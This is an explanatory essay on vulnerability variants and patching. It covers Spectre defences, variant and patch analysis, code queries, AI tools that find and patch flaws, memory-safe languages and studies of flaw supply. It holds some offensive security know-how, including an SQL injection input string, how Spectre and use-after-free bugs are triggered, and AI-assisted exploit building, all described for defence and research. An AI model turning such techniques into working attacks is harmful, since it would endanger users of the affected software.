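There are many ways to build a Spectre attack. Randal argues that potentially any predictor can start one and that potentially any shared part of the processor can serve as the side channel that leaks the secret. If a processor had six predictors and ten side channels, for example, there would be 60 combinations. Securing one predictor would remove ten of them, and closing one side channel would remove six. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) describes leaks that appear only when two kinds of prediction interact, so testing each kind alone would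 miss them. Chipmakers also keep adding predictors. Some recent Apple chips predict the values a program will read from memory, and researchers have used this to steal data from the Safari and Chrome browsers.

The contrast with Meltdown is not absolute. In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran automated tests on six Intel and AMD processors and found four new leaks, including one that exposed data from one virtual machine to another. AMD issued four CVEs in response. The researchers also complain that vendors often test a defence by confirming that the known proof of concept no longer works, the same habit that produces incomplete software patches.

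Randal thinks speculation can be made safe. In her view, the root cause is logic flaws in how chipmakers have implemented it, and newer proposals promise broader protection with less overhead. If she is right, a future chip could predict branches without leaking secrets. One family of proposals was meant to do this by hiding the traces that speculation leaves in the cache, but *Speculative Interference Attacks* (2021) broke them. So far, no fast processor on the market seems to have the kind of comprehensive protection she wants.

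### What it would cost to stop speculating

*dfence* (Davoli, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on a standard set of test programs. Adding fences throughout the code increased running time by about 300%, so a one-hour job would take four hours. A gentler method called speculative load hardening lets the processor continue but replaces sensitive values with zeros whenever a branch prediction was wrong. Its thorough form added about 150%, so the same job would take two and a half hours. Both figures are for protecting against variant 1 alone by changing the software. A chip designed from the start without speculation might do better or worse.

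Removing speculation from one small part of the system can be practical. Wiebing and Giuffrida were surprised to find that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips don't speculatively execute past indirect branches in the kernel. They left those chips out of the rest of their study because their attacks had nothing to exploit. Zen 4 still predicts returns, so it needs Safe RET. Intel offers a setting that disables indirect branch prediction on some chips, but the setting is off by default.

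### Defences that come with a proof

Some researchers now try to prove that a defence works instead of waiting for someone to break it. *Triosecuris* (Baumann, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers both main variants of Spectre and attacks on the return stack buffer. Before an indirect call, the program saves the address it intends to call. Every function that the program might call this way begins by comparing its own address with the saved one. The two always match in normal running, so a mismatch means that the processor has followed a wrong prediction. The program then sets a flag, and while the flag is set, it replaces with zero any value that could leak. The program checks returns with a similar comparison.

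The guarantee is that speculation reveals nothing extra. Let L(p, s) be everything an attacker can observe when program p runs from starting state s without speculation. Let L\*(p, s) be the same with speculation, however the attacker steers the predictions, and let T(p) be the protected version of p. Then for any two starting states s₁ and s₂,

if L(p, s₁) = L(p, s₂), then L\*(T(p), s₁) = L\*(T(p), s₂).

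If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart by watching the original program run normally, speculation in the protected program won't help them do so. Baumann and colleagues proved this in about 6,800 lines of computer-checked proof.

The proof applies to a simple programming language and an idealised version of an Intel feature that restricts where indirect calls can land. Nobody has yet built the defence into a real compiler or measured how much it slows programs down. The proof also assumes that only genuine call instructions add entries to the return stack buffer. Inception violates that assumption on older AMD chips, although Triosecuris is designed around Intel's hardware. More generally, outsiders don't know exactly which kinds of speculation current processors perform, as *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* points out.

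Davoli and colleagues propose changing the hardware by adding an instruction, dfence, that holds back one chosen value until the processor has confirmed the predictions that value depends on, while other work continues. They proved that it protects correctly marked programs against variant 1 and against attacks that exploit wrong predictions about whether a read depends on an earlier write. They assume that other defences deal with variant 2. The average slowdown on cryptographic code was under 1%, but that code is an easy case because its developers already label secrets and avoid leaking them in ordinary ways. The researchers tested the instruction on a prototype processor.

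A proved defence can still fail if one of its assumptions is false, as retpoline did. But Baumann and colleagues wrote their assumptions down, so a chipmaker can check whether its hardware meets them. Trujillo and Yan had to work out for themselves that so many defences assumed nothing would interfere in the gap.

### Use in real attacks

Researchers carried out every attack described here, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a criminal or a spy stealing data with Spectre. Schwarzl and Pedersen found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness in Workers over three years.

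One likely reason is that attackers have easier options. The attacker in the TONTOU demonstration must already be able to run code on the machine, and then needs around half an hour for a 50% chance of finding one file. Exploiting an ordinary kernel bug is faster and often gives full control. Many earlier demonstrations also assumed a lot. Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape* criticises cloud-server research that assumed the attacker had already installed malware on the host. It credits VMScape, another variant 2 attack from ETH Zurich, with attacking the host from inside a rented virtual machine instead. Cloud companies are most at risk because unrelated customers share their processors.

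The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A Spectre attack only reads memory, so it may leave nothing for investigators to find, and Cloudflare's detector missed an attack of the type it was built to catch. Still, the people known to have moved from each blocked method to the next were academics, who gain from publishing a new attack even when it is slow. The JScript series is better evidence of what attackers do after a patch, because it shows a real attacker returning repeatedly to the same type of flaw.

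## Can defenders find the variants first?

Defenders can often find variants first, because they usually have the source code and can start from a flaw they already understand. Microsoft once searched its code for the pattern behind one flaw and found four more critical flaws. AI systems now find many flaws, but in a 2026 study two leading models wrote complete, harmless fixes only about a quarter of the time. A search for variants also depends on a theory of what caused the original flaw, so it misses any variants the theory doesn't cover.

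### Four practices

Stone recommends four kinds of analysis when a flaw comes to light.

| Practice | What goes in | What the analyst does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause analysis | The exploit or bug report, and the program | Traces the failure back to the underlying mistake and asks how it got there | A statement of the cause |
| Variant analysis | The statement of the cause | Searches for the same mistake elsewhere and reads the surrounding component closely | A list of further flaws to fix |
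| Patch analysis | The statement of the cause, and the proposed patch | Looks for ways to trigger the cause that the patch doesn't block | Gaps in the patch, or some confidence that it has none |
| Exploit technique analysis | The attacker's exploit | Works out what ability the flaw gave the attacker and how they used it | A mitigation against the technique |

Defenders generally have to analyze the root cause first, because they rely on that analysis to search for variants and for gaps in the patch. Project Zero's template for this analysis, which Stone published, also covers earlier related bugs, how the attacker might have found the flaw, and whether developers could remove the whole bug class. The work is slow, and when the team began publishing these analyses, it had finished eight for the 20 zero-days of 2019.

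Patch analysis can catch flaws that variant analysis misses. If FreeType's developers had searched their whole library in 2014 for other multiplications that might overflow, they would still have missed the flaw that attackers used in 2020, which was in the lines they had just patched. Testing the patched code with an image 65,636 pixels wide would have exposed it. Stone encourages vendors to show their planned fix to the person who reported the original flaw, who may think of such a test.

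Exploit technique analysis is useful even when the other three fail. For example, a mitigation against the one method the JScript attacker used would have slowed them down even while Microsoft's patches were incomplete. Stone says vendors do this less often than they patch, and that outsiders could help more if companies shared captured exploits more readily.

### From one flaw to a search pattern

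Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) works through a flaw in the Edge browser. Edge had a function that a web page's script could call with an array and a number:

```
function(array, number):
    address = location of the array's memory
    n = number, converted to an integer
    work on the memory at address
```

A script could pass an object in place of the number. The browser converted the object to an integer by running code that the object supplied, and that code could free the array's memory. The last line then used the freed memory, a use-after-free bug.

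An analyst looking for variants has to decide which details of the function matter. A narrow pattern might match this way of getting an address, followed by an integer conversion and then a use of the address. Microsoft's pattern replaced the integer conversion with any call that might run a script. A broad pattern would match any stored address and any call. The table applies all three patterns to five invented functions.

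| Function | Vulnerable? | Narrow pattern | Microsoft's pattern | Broad pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts to an integer, as in the original | yes | found | found | found |
| Converts to text instead | yes | missed | found | found |
| Gets the address from a different routine | yes | missed | missed | found |
| Writes to a log, which runs no script | no | ignored | ignored | false alarm |
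| Looks up the address again after converting | no | false alarm | false alarm | false alarm |

The broad pattern finds all three vulnerable functions here, along with two false alarms. In a real browser, though, very many functions store an address and then call something, so an analyst would have to read much of the program by hand.

Microsoft's engineers identified the internal function that runs a script's conversion code and had the query find every function that calls it, directly or through other functions. Because they didn't rely on a list of calls that might run a script, the query also covered calls they had never thought of. It found four more flaws, all of which Microsoft rated critical.

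### Code queries and fuzzers

Microsoft wrote this pattern in the query language of Semmle, the company that developed CodeQL. Tools of this kind turn a program's source code into a database, so that an analyst can ask for every place with a certain structure. A query written for one product also works on others. Microsoft's engineers had found a faulty overflow check in Chakra, Edge's script engine:

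```
if x + y < x: report an overflow
```

The check works for large number formats, where a sum that is too big wraps round to a small number. But the compiler adds 16-bit numbers in a 32-bit format, where 65,000 plus 1,000 is 66,000. The check detects no overflow, and the sum becomes 464 if the program then stores it in 16 bits. A query for this mistake found no further cases in Chakra but several in other parts of Windows.

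Outsiders can use the same method. *Make Memcpy Safe Again*, from the security company CyberArk, describes how one custom query for risky uses of a standard memory-copying function found seven new vulnerabilities in the video software FFmpeg. Such queries usually produce false alarms too. CyberArk's *Vulnhalla* reports that running ready-made queries on several open-source projects produced "a massive flood of results", which the company now filters with a language model.

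Microsoft stores its queries and reruns them periodically, which also helps to catch mistakes that developers repeat later. Yet the first of the JScript attacks came four months after August 2018, when Microsoft described this work and had already been using the tool for about a year. It isn't public whether anyone at Microsoft ran a suitable query on JScript. If someone did, either the pattern was too narrow or the results didn't reach the people writing the patches.

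A fuzzer searches by feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and recording which ones make it fail. When somebody finds a flaw that the fuzzer missed, Stone suggests working out why and changing the fuzzer, since it may be missing others for the same reason. In the FreeType case, about half of all widths above 65,535 would have passed the 2014 check, so an engineer whose fuzzer had missed the flaw should ask whether the fuzzer ever produced a font containing a readable image that wide. Stone gives no figures on how often such changes uncover new flaws.

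### Learning from past fixes

To find places that patches had missed, Liu and colleagues tried searching automatically for repeated repairs. They collected the patches for 1,615 Linux kernel CVEs and split them into 2,753 single-file changes. A program called FixMiner reduced each change to its structure, such as "adds a condition that returns an error", and found 311 distinct patterns. When a patch had made the same kind of change in many similar components, the researchers checked by hand whether it had missed one.

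They found two incomplete fixes. One was a 2017 patch that changed how the kernel looks for free space in a program's memory. Developers had applied it to a dozen processor types. In 2018 other developers added support for a processor type called NDS32, reusing existing code that lacked the fix. The original patch therefore covered every processor type that needed it when it shipped, and only a later search could have caught the omission.

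The other involved drivers for digital television receivers. The buffer for one type of message held six bytes, but several drivers accepted lengths of up to 15. A patch corrected some of them, but at least five other drivers had no length check. Kernel developers had already fixed those drivers as ordinary bugs, without a CVE.

The method found only two variants from 1,615 CVEs, and one of them no longer needed fixing. It also detects only places where developers failed to apply a repair to similar code. It can't find a check that tests the wrong thing, for instance, so it would have missed more than half of the 26 kernel cases described earlier.

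Qi and colleagues examined whether existing tools could detect from a first patch that a second would be needed. They trained seven machine-learning models on functions from ordinary, single-patch fixes, then tested them on incomplete fixes. A good model should classify the code as vulnerable before the final patch and safe after it. The middle column below is calculated from their results.

| Model | Still-vulnerable code flagged | Fully fixed code flagged | Overall accuracy |
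|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 10.2% | 7.6% | 45.4% |
| PDBERT | 10.3% | 8.1% | 45.3% |
| UniXcoder | 13.8% | 12.6% | 45.4% |
| VulBERTa | 0.3% | 0.2% | 43.0% |
| LineVul | 2.9% | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| Devign | 63.2% | 66.3% | 43.6% |
| ReVeal | 50.2% | 51.8% | 48.9% |

The models seem to have been guessing, since each flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code, to within about three percentage points. Qi and colleagues go further and call the results worse than random guessing, because every accuracy is below 50%. Always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 57%, since 738 of the 1,294 test samples were vulnerable. The models tended to give a function the same label before the first patch, between patches, and after the last, probably because each patch changed only a small part of it.

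Tools that look for copies of known vulnerable code did better. Qi and colleagues gave two of them the first patch in a series and asked them to find the other places that later patches had fixed. FIRE found 52% of these places and wrongly flagged 5% of the fixed ones. ReDebug found 17%, with almost no false alarms. FIRE's 52% is well below the 90% it achieves on its usual test, but with so few false alarms it is still worth running.

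### AI as a finder

Qi and colleagues left out large language models, which might have seen the published fixes during training. Those models have since become the most productive way to find flaws. Google's AI agent Big Sleep began in 2024 by looking for variants. Its developers gave it recent changes to the database engine SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that remained unfixed. It found an exploitable memory error before the code reached an official release. Starting from a known change made the task much smaller than searching the whole program for any flaw.

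By 2026, AI systems no longer needed such a narrow starting point. LWN's *Firefox* reports Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's developers had found no type of flaw that people can discover but the model can't. The total doesn't separate variants of old flaws from new flaws, but with so many fixes, Mozilla probably removed some variants.

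A count of real finds also leaves out the false alarms, which someone has to check along with the real finds. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested leading models on single functions and found false positive rates of 15 to 46%. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled about 65% of the 150 samples vulnerable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 69%.

Judging a patch requires the finer distinction between a check that works and one that only appears to. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) tests this on flaws that let web users reach things they shouldn't. Each test takes a real fix and alters it in one respect, so that a check remains but no longer restricts access. Of 31 altered fixes, Anthropic's Claude Code flagged 27 and OpenAI's Codex CLI flagged 30, but Codex also flagged more of the real fixes. Claude Code judged both versions correctly in 24 pairs, and Codex did so in 23.

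That is about three quarters of the pairs, far better than the older models did on Qi and colleagues' test. However, the two tests used different flaws, and artificial near misses may be easier to spot than real ones. The result suggests that vendors, who often skip patch analysis for lack of time, could now run it on every security fix.

### AI as a fixer: the FLAWED study

The evidence on AI-written patches comes mainly from the FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects") study by Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password. Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, interviewed one of its authors about how the team chose the six vulnerabilities. The team wanted serious flaws that defenders would hurry to fix, and flaws less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the solution in training. Every complete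 fix also needed changes in several places.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the method. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, under three configurations and nine prompts, some of which contained deliberately wrong information. That made 6,480 attempts. The researchers excluded 400 in which a model appeared to have looked up the official fix, and sorted the remaining 6,080 by outcome:

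- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% fixed it but also changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it exploitable, introduced a new vulnerability, or both.

The headline "half don't work" refers to the last group. The researchers had expected more than 67% of patches to be in the first.

More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were also narrow, blocking the route to the dangerous operation but leaving the operation in place. One of the six flaws, in the programming framework Spring AI, let attackers' text reach a component that could run it as code. The sound repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but both models often used a blocklist instead, neutralising certain characters in the text. 1Password judged that only 17% of all the patches fixed the flaw robustly.

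These percentages are less exact than they look. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile critique, points out limits that the paper itself reports. The two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fix as correct, but the one for the Linux flaw contained an off-by-one error. Of 783 AI patches for that flaw, 248 reintroduced the same error, and the graders caught 24.

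The charge of disinformation seems too strong because the researchers disclosed these problems, though 1Password's summary should have mentioned them. The Linux error and a similar Chrome error both made patches look better than they were, so the true share of clean fixes may be below 26%. The critique's objection that the study has no human comparison group is stronger. The Linux maintainers made the off-by-one error themselves and needed a second patch to correct it.

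Other features of the study made the models look worse. The average includes results from prompts that contained wrong information, and 1Password reports feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the researchers didn't test newer models such as Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol. The study therefore shows that two models from mid-2026 often wrote incomplete patches for hard flaws. It doesn't show that they did so more often than people, or that current models still do.

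An attempted patch cost two to three dollars, including automated validation but not confirmation that the flaw was gone. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended testing each patch by running code, with experts doing the final review.

### The analyst's idea of the cause

Variant analysis finds only code that shares the feature the analyst took to be the cause. In September 2019, for instance, Microsoft's engineers had to decide what had caused CVE-2019-1367, the flaw in JScript's sorting. Each description below fits that flaw but leads to a very different search.

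| Cause, as an analyst might have put it | Flaws in the series that a search could find |
|---|---|
| The garbage collector doesn't track the array of arguments during sorting | CVE-2019-1367 |
| It doesn't track that array during any callback | the above and CVE-2019-1429 |
| It doesn't track arguments during any callback, whether in the array or by name | the above and CVE-2020-0674 |
| It doesn't track everything still in use during a callback | all five |

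The exploit for CVE-2019-1367 doesn't show which description is right, but only the last one also covers CVE-2018-8653. Microsoft had already patched that flaw, which involved neither sorting nor arguments. Comparing a flaw with its predecessors is therefore an easy way to test a theory of its cause, which is a good reason to include a question about earlier bugs in the template.

In the notation used earlier, V is the set of everything that triggers the root cause. If S is the set of code that matches the search pattern, the search can find only the part of V that lies inside S. The analyst can see S but not V, so when a search returns nothing, the analyst can't tell whether no variants remain or the pattern described the wrong thing.

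Reading the whole component without looking for a particular pattern avoids some of this problem. Horn found his Mali flaws that way, and Stone counts such audits as variant analysis. They take skilled people weeks, so AI systems that can read code cheaply could help a lot.

But they too can be misled about the cause. Underhill reports that the models in the FLAWED study fixed the flaw in 65.0% of attempts when the prompt gave correct guidance and in 50.4% when it gave none. The 65.0% evidently includes patches that changed the program's behaviour, since 1Password puts clean fixes with correct guidance at 31%. With wrong guidance the rate fell to 15.2%, and the models often followed that guidance even when the results of running the code contradicted it.

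## Can fixing end a class of flaws or use up the supply?

A design change can come close to ending a class of flaws in the code it covers. Google has found one memory error in about five million lines of Android code written in Rust, and caught it before release. It is less clear whether fixing flaws one at a time ever uses up the supply. A 2006 study of the operating system OpenBSD found a slow decline, but in 2026 an AI model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox after people had spent two decades looking for them.

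### Keeping data apart from commands

Websites usually keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types text that the database reads as part of a command. The mistake is to build the command by joining pieces of text, as in this simplified version:

```
command = "find users where name = '" + name + "'"
```

A visitor who enters `x' or 'a'='a` turns this into a request for every user who is named x or for whom a equals a, which is every user.

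A developer could refuse quotation marks. But that blocklist would miss attacks through numerical fields, which need no quotation marks, and it would turn away anyone called O'Brien. A parameterised query avoids both problems:

```
command = "find users where name = ?"
run command, with name as the value of ?
```

The database works out the structure of the command before it reads the name, so nothing a visitor types can change that structure. In the earlier notation, V is empty for this query. The developer doesn't need a list of dangerous inputs, and a user named O'Brien can log in despite the apostrophe.

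However, a placeholder can only stand for a value, not the name of a table or column. Developers who let users choose how to sort a list therefore sometimes go back to joining text, and plenty of old code still builds all its queries that way. SQL injection is now easy to avoid, but it still occurs. There seems to be no good industry-wide count of these flaws from before and after developers adopted placeholders. The evidence is a little better for cross-site scripting, where the remedy also stops data from acting as commands. Woo and colleagues found that very few patches for cross-site scripting needed a supplementary patch, and Google (2024) lists it among the classes of flaws that safer programming tools have eliminated.

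### Languages that rule out memory errors

C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, leave programmers to keep track of memory themselves. In Rust, the compiler does much of this work. Each piece of memory has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the memory after giving it away:

```
picture = load a picture
hand picture over to the printer    (the printer now owns it and will free it)
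show picture on the screen          (the compiler refuses to build this)
```

A C compiler would accept the same program, and the last line could be a use-after-free. Rust also checks each access to a list while the program runs, so an overflow stops the program instead of corrupting memory.

Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over the same period. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

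The share of memory flaws also seems to have fallen partly because other flaws increased. Google projected 36 memory flaws for all of 2024. If those were 24% of the total, Android had about 150 flaws that year, and 114 had other causes. The same arithmetic for 2019 gives about 290 flaws, of which 70 had other causes. So other flaws rose by more than half while memory flaws fell by about five sixths. Android also grew during those years, and researchers may have turned to other flaws as memory errors became scarcer.

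Android's Rust code has had far fewer memory flaws per line than its C and C++ code. Vander Stoep puts the historical density in C and C++ at about 1,000 per million lines and estimates 0.2 for Rust, based on one flaw in roughly five million lines. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even if Google was lucky and should have expected five or six, the Rust density would be only about one per million lines.

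The flaw was a buffer overflow in "unsafe" code in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Roughly 4% of Android's Rust is unsafe code, where developers can do things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware. Android's standard memory allocator would have made the flaw unexploitable, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with forbidden zones that crash the program if it tries to access them.

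Many thorough repairs are unpopular because they cause disruption, but Rust seems to have caused little at Google. The Android team reverses medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++, and code review takes about 25% less time. These comparisons cover similar-sized changes by overlapping groups of developers. But Google didn't assign the work at random, so easier projects may have gone to Rust.

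Chrome has also replaced its older parsers for PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions. The FreeType flaw that returned in 2020 was a buffer overflow in this kind of code. A Rust programmer can still put a size check one line too late, but the oversized image would then normally crash the program instead of overwriting its memory. Rust doesn't prevent mistakes about what a program should allow. Roundcube's filter could have had the same flaw in Rust, and Linux developers could still have forgotten the check in tmpfs.

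### Why old code gets safer

Google's results came faster than the amount of rewritten code would suggest, because most memory flaws are in new or recently changed code. Google models the flaws left in a piece of code after t years as

flaws left = flaws at the start × e^(−t/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With a λ of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, which is the ratio Google gives for Android and Chromium. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source projects in 2022, it is 3.4.

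The table below applies the formula to an invented program that starts with 1,000 flaws, with λ at 2.5 years.

| New flaws added each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 753 | 352 | 264 |
| 0 | 670 | 135 | 18 |

In the first row, developers fix 400 flaws a year but are no better off after a decade, because their colleagues add 400 more each year. In the last row, they search no harder, and nearly all the flaws disappear. In Google's own simulation, which is less simple, the code base doubles every six years and new code takes ten years to move to safe languages. Memory flaws still fall sharply, even though the total amount of unsafe code grows.

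Measured lifetimes include only flaws that somebody found. A flaw that has sat unnoticed for twenty years doesn't raise the average, and if researchers mostly read new code, old code will look safer than it is. The drop in Android's reported memory flaws is real, but its old code may look safe partly because people examined it less.

### Apple's hardware checks

Apple writes new code in its own safe language, Swift, and has also made memory errors in its existing code harder to exploit. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a system built into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It gives each block of memory a secret tag, and any address that refers to the block has to carry the same tag:

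```
whenever the program uses an address:
    if the address's tag matches the tag on the memory: allow
    otherwise: stop the program
```

Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow into the next block fails the check. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which stops a use-after-free because the old address still carries the old tag. Tagging is a mitigation, but it covers most of a class of flaws at once. The attacker usually gets a crash instead of control of the phone.

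Apple's own team attacked the design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains, which combine several flaws, that real spyware had used, and Apple published the results for six of them. The team couldn't restore any of the chains, even by swapping in new flaws. The design can miss an overflow that stays inside a single block, because the whole block has one tag. Apple says such flaws are extremely rare and seldom enough for a full attack. Apple was testing its own design, but it also tried newer flaws that it thought had the best chance of getting through.

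In May 2026, about eight months after Apple's announcement, the security company Calif reported a working exploit for the Mac's kernel with these checks switched on. Calif built the exploit in about a week with help from Claude Mythos Preview, and believes it is the first public one. In November, Calif posted a video of what it said was an exploit running on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's hardened setting for people at high risk. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), Calif had released no technical details by 8 November.

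Known attacks on up-to-date iPhones remain rare. In *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks*, Fadilpašić (2026) describes a September flaw as only the second such zero-day Apple had patched that year. This fits Apple's claim that exploits have become more expensive, although the count leaves out attacks nobody noticed.

Some attackers now target people with older software. The security firm Sekoia described a campaign in November 2026 that infected iPhones and Android phones through websites, using only flaws that vendors had already patched. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026) reports that criminals now use spyware once reserved for governments. Because enough people hadn't installed the fixes for old flaws, these attackers didn't need a new class of flaw.

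### Rebuilding iMessage and retiring Internet Explorer

In 2019 Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero presented flaws in iMessage that let an attacker take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. Apple redesigned how the phone handles messages instead of patching the flaws one by one, and released the redesign with iOS 14, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws*.

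A new component called BlastDoor, written in Swift, now examines incoming messages in isolation from the rest of the phone. Apple also made it harder for attackers to reach the phone's shared cache, a large block of system code that earlier attacks had relied on. It limited how quickly an attacker can retry after a failure, so an exploit that once took minutes could take hours or days. This limit works whatever the underlying flaw is. Apple didn't explain these changes, and Silvanovich's colleague Samuel Groß worked them out by reverse engineering the software.

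In 2021 the spyware company NSO Group got around the redesign by attacking iPhones with a file disguised as an animated picture, which iMessage still processed outside BlastDoor. Apple later moved that processing into BlastDoor. In Stone's terms, the redesign was sound but not comprehensive. The attack still used a memory error, so NSO had moved to unprotected code rather than to another class of flaw.

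Removing a component gets rid of its flaws only if nothing else uses it. Microsoft retired the Internet Explorer application on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022, but kept the browser's engines in Windows for other programs. That October, according to Google's Threat Analysis Group, North Korean hackers sent Office documents that opened web content in the old browser engine and exploited a flaw in JScript9, the successor to the JScript engine that Microsoft had patched five times. Anyone who opened the document could be attacked, even if they never used Internet Explorer.

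### Rescorla's doubt

Most software never gets a redesign like these, and its developers rely on finding and fixing flaws one at a time. In 2004 and 2005, the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether this makes software measurably safer. His argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* starts from the fact that announcing a flaw causes some attacks, because many people install the fix late.

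Let C_pub be the damage done after a flaw becomes public, and C_priv the damage done by attackers who know about it before anyone else does. If the person who finds a flaw keeps quiet, let p be the chance that an attacker later finds it too. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million. Reporting a flaw then lowers expected losses only if the chance that someone else would find it is above 80%. If a program has so many flaws that two people hardly ever find the same one, that chance is close to zero and reporting does more harm than good.

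Rescorla had no direct data on p, so he looked for signs that the supply was shrinking. If each fix removes a noticeable part of the supply, people should find fewer flaws in a given version of a program as it ages. He used the May 2003 version of ICAT, a US government database, to examine Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). He fitted both a straight line and an exponential curve to the data and found no significant decline in any of the four systems.

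He also grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws that he could date, he got a half-life of about two and a half years, but he thought this overstated how fast the supply shrinks, because programs released late in the period couldn't yet have old flaws, which made old flaws look rare.

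Rescorla couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, but he didn't show that the rate was constant. With only 39 flaws spread over about three years, even a substantial decline could easily go undetected. His dates were also rough, because ICAT didn't record when a flaw entered the code and he had to use the earliest version listed as affected. He recommended putting somewhat less effort into finding routine flaws and more into installing patches quickly and recovering from attacks, but made an exception for research on new classes of flaws and on automatic ways of finding them.

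### The decline in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter set out to answer Rescorla with better dates. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security and kept a public record of every code change. They reasoned that if flaws weren't declining there, they probably weren't declining anywhere.

They combined OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases and found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005. They then checked old versions of the code by hand to find when each flaw first appeared. Of the 140, 87 were already in version 2.3, where the study began. Later changes to the code couldn't add to this group, so new mistakes couldn't hide a fall in reports about it.

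People reported 58 of these original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence ranges, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. Ozment and Schechter also tried seven statistical models, and one fitted the data acceptably. Under that model, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days at the start to 42 days at the end. People had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42 still in the code.

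The decline was slow. Half of the reported original flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, an earlier analysis by Ozment, had found a faster decline, but Ozment now refers readers to the 2006 results, in which the decline starts later and is less rapid.

The study is weaker evidence about variants because Ozment and Schechter counted closely related flaws as one if they were found within a few days of each other, to keep the data points independent. They also counted some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, and they acknowledge that this could make the supply seem to run out faster than it did.

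Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so falling interest in an old version would look the same as a shrinking supply of flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in Mozilla's projects the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The effect of attention is even clearer in the encryption library OpenSSL. After a serious flaw drew more attention to it in 2014, developers found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low count of vulnerabilities may only mean that few people are looking.

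A longer study supports the finding of a decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities over nine. They found that both became safer with age, but that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. This is roughly what the decay model predicts for a project that keeps fixing old flaws without changing how it writes new code.

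### Sparse or dense?

If a program's flaws are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable part of what attackers could find, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one flaw can soon find another. Rescorla's results are compatible with dense flaws, while Ozment and Schechter's results suggest that the flaws in OpenBSD were sparse enough for people to noticeably reduce their number within a decade.

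Overlap between searches gives a more direct estimate. If two people search independently and find a and b flaws, with m in common, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab/m.

Suppose one person finds 30 flaws in a program and another finds 20. If they have 12 in common, the program has about 50 flaws, and fixing the first person's 30 removes 60% of them. If they have only one in common, the program has about 600, and fixing the same 30 removes 5%.

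When Rescorla's paper circulated, a critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question. Some evidence now supports the critic. Beer's sources told him that Project Zero's finds matched flaws already for sale. According to an OpenAI report quoted in a Hacker News comment, the company's Codex Security tool independently found code patterns matching four of six flaws that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a small networking program.

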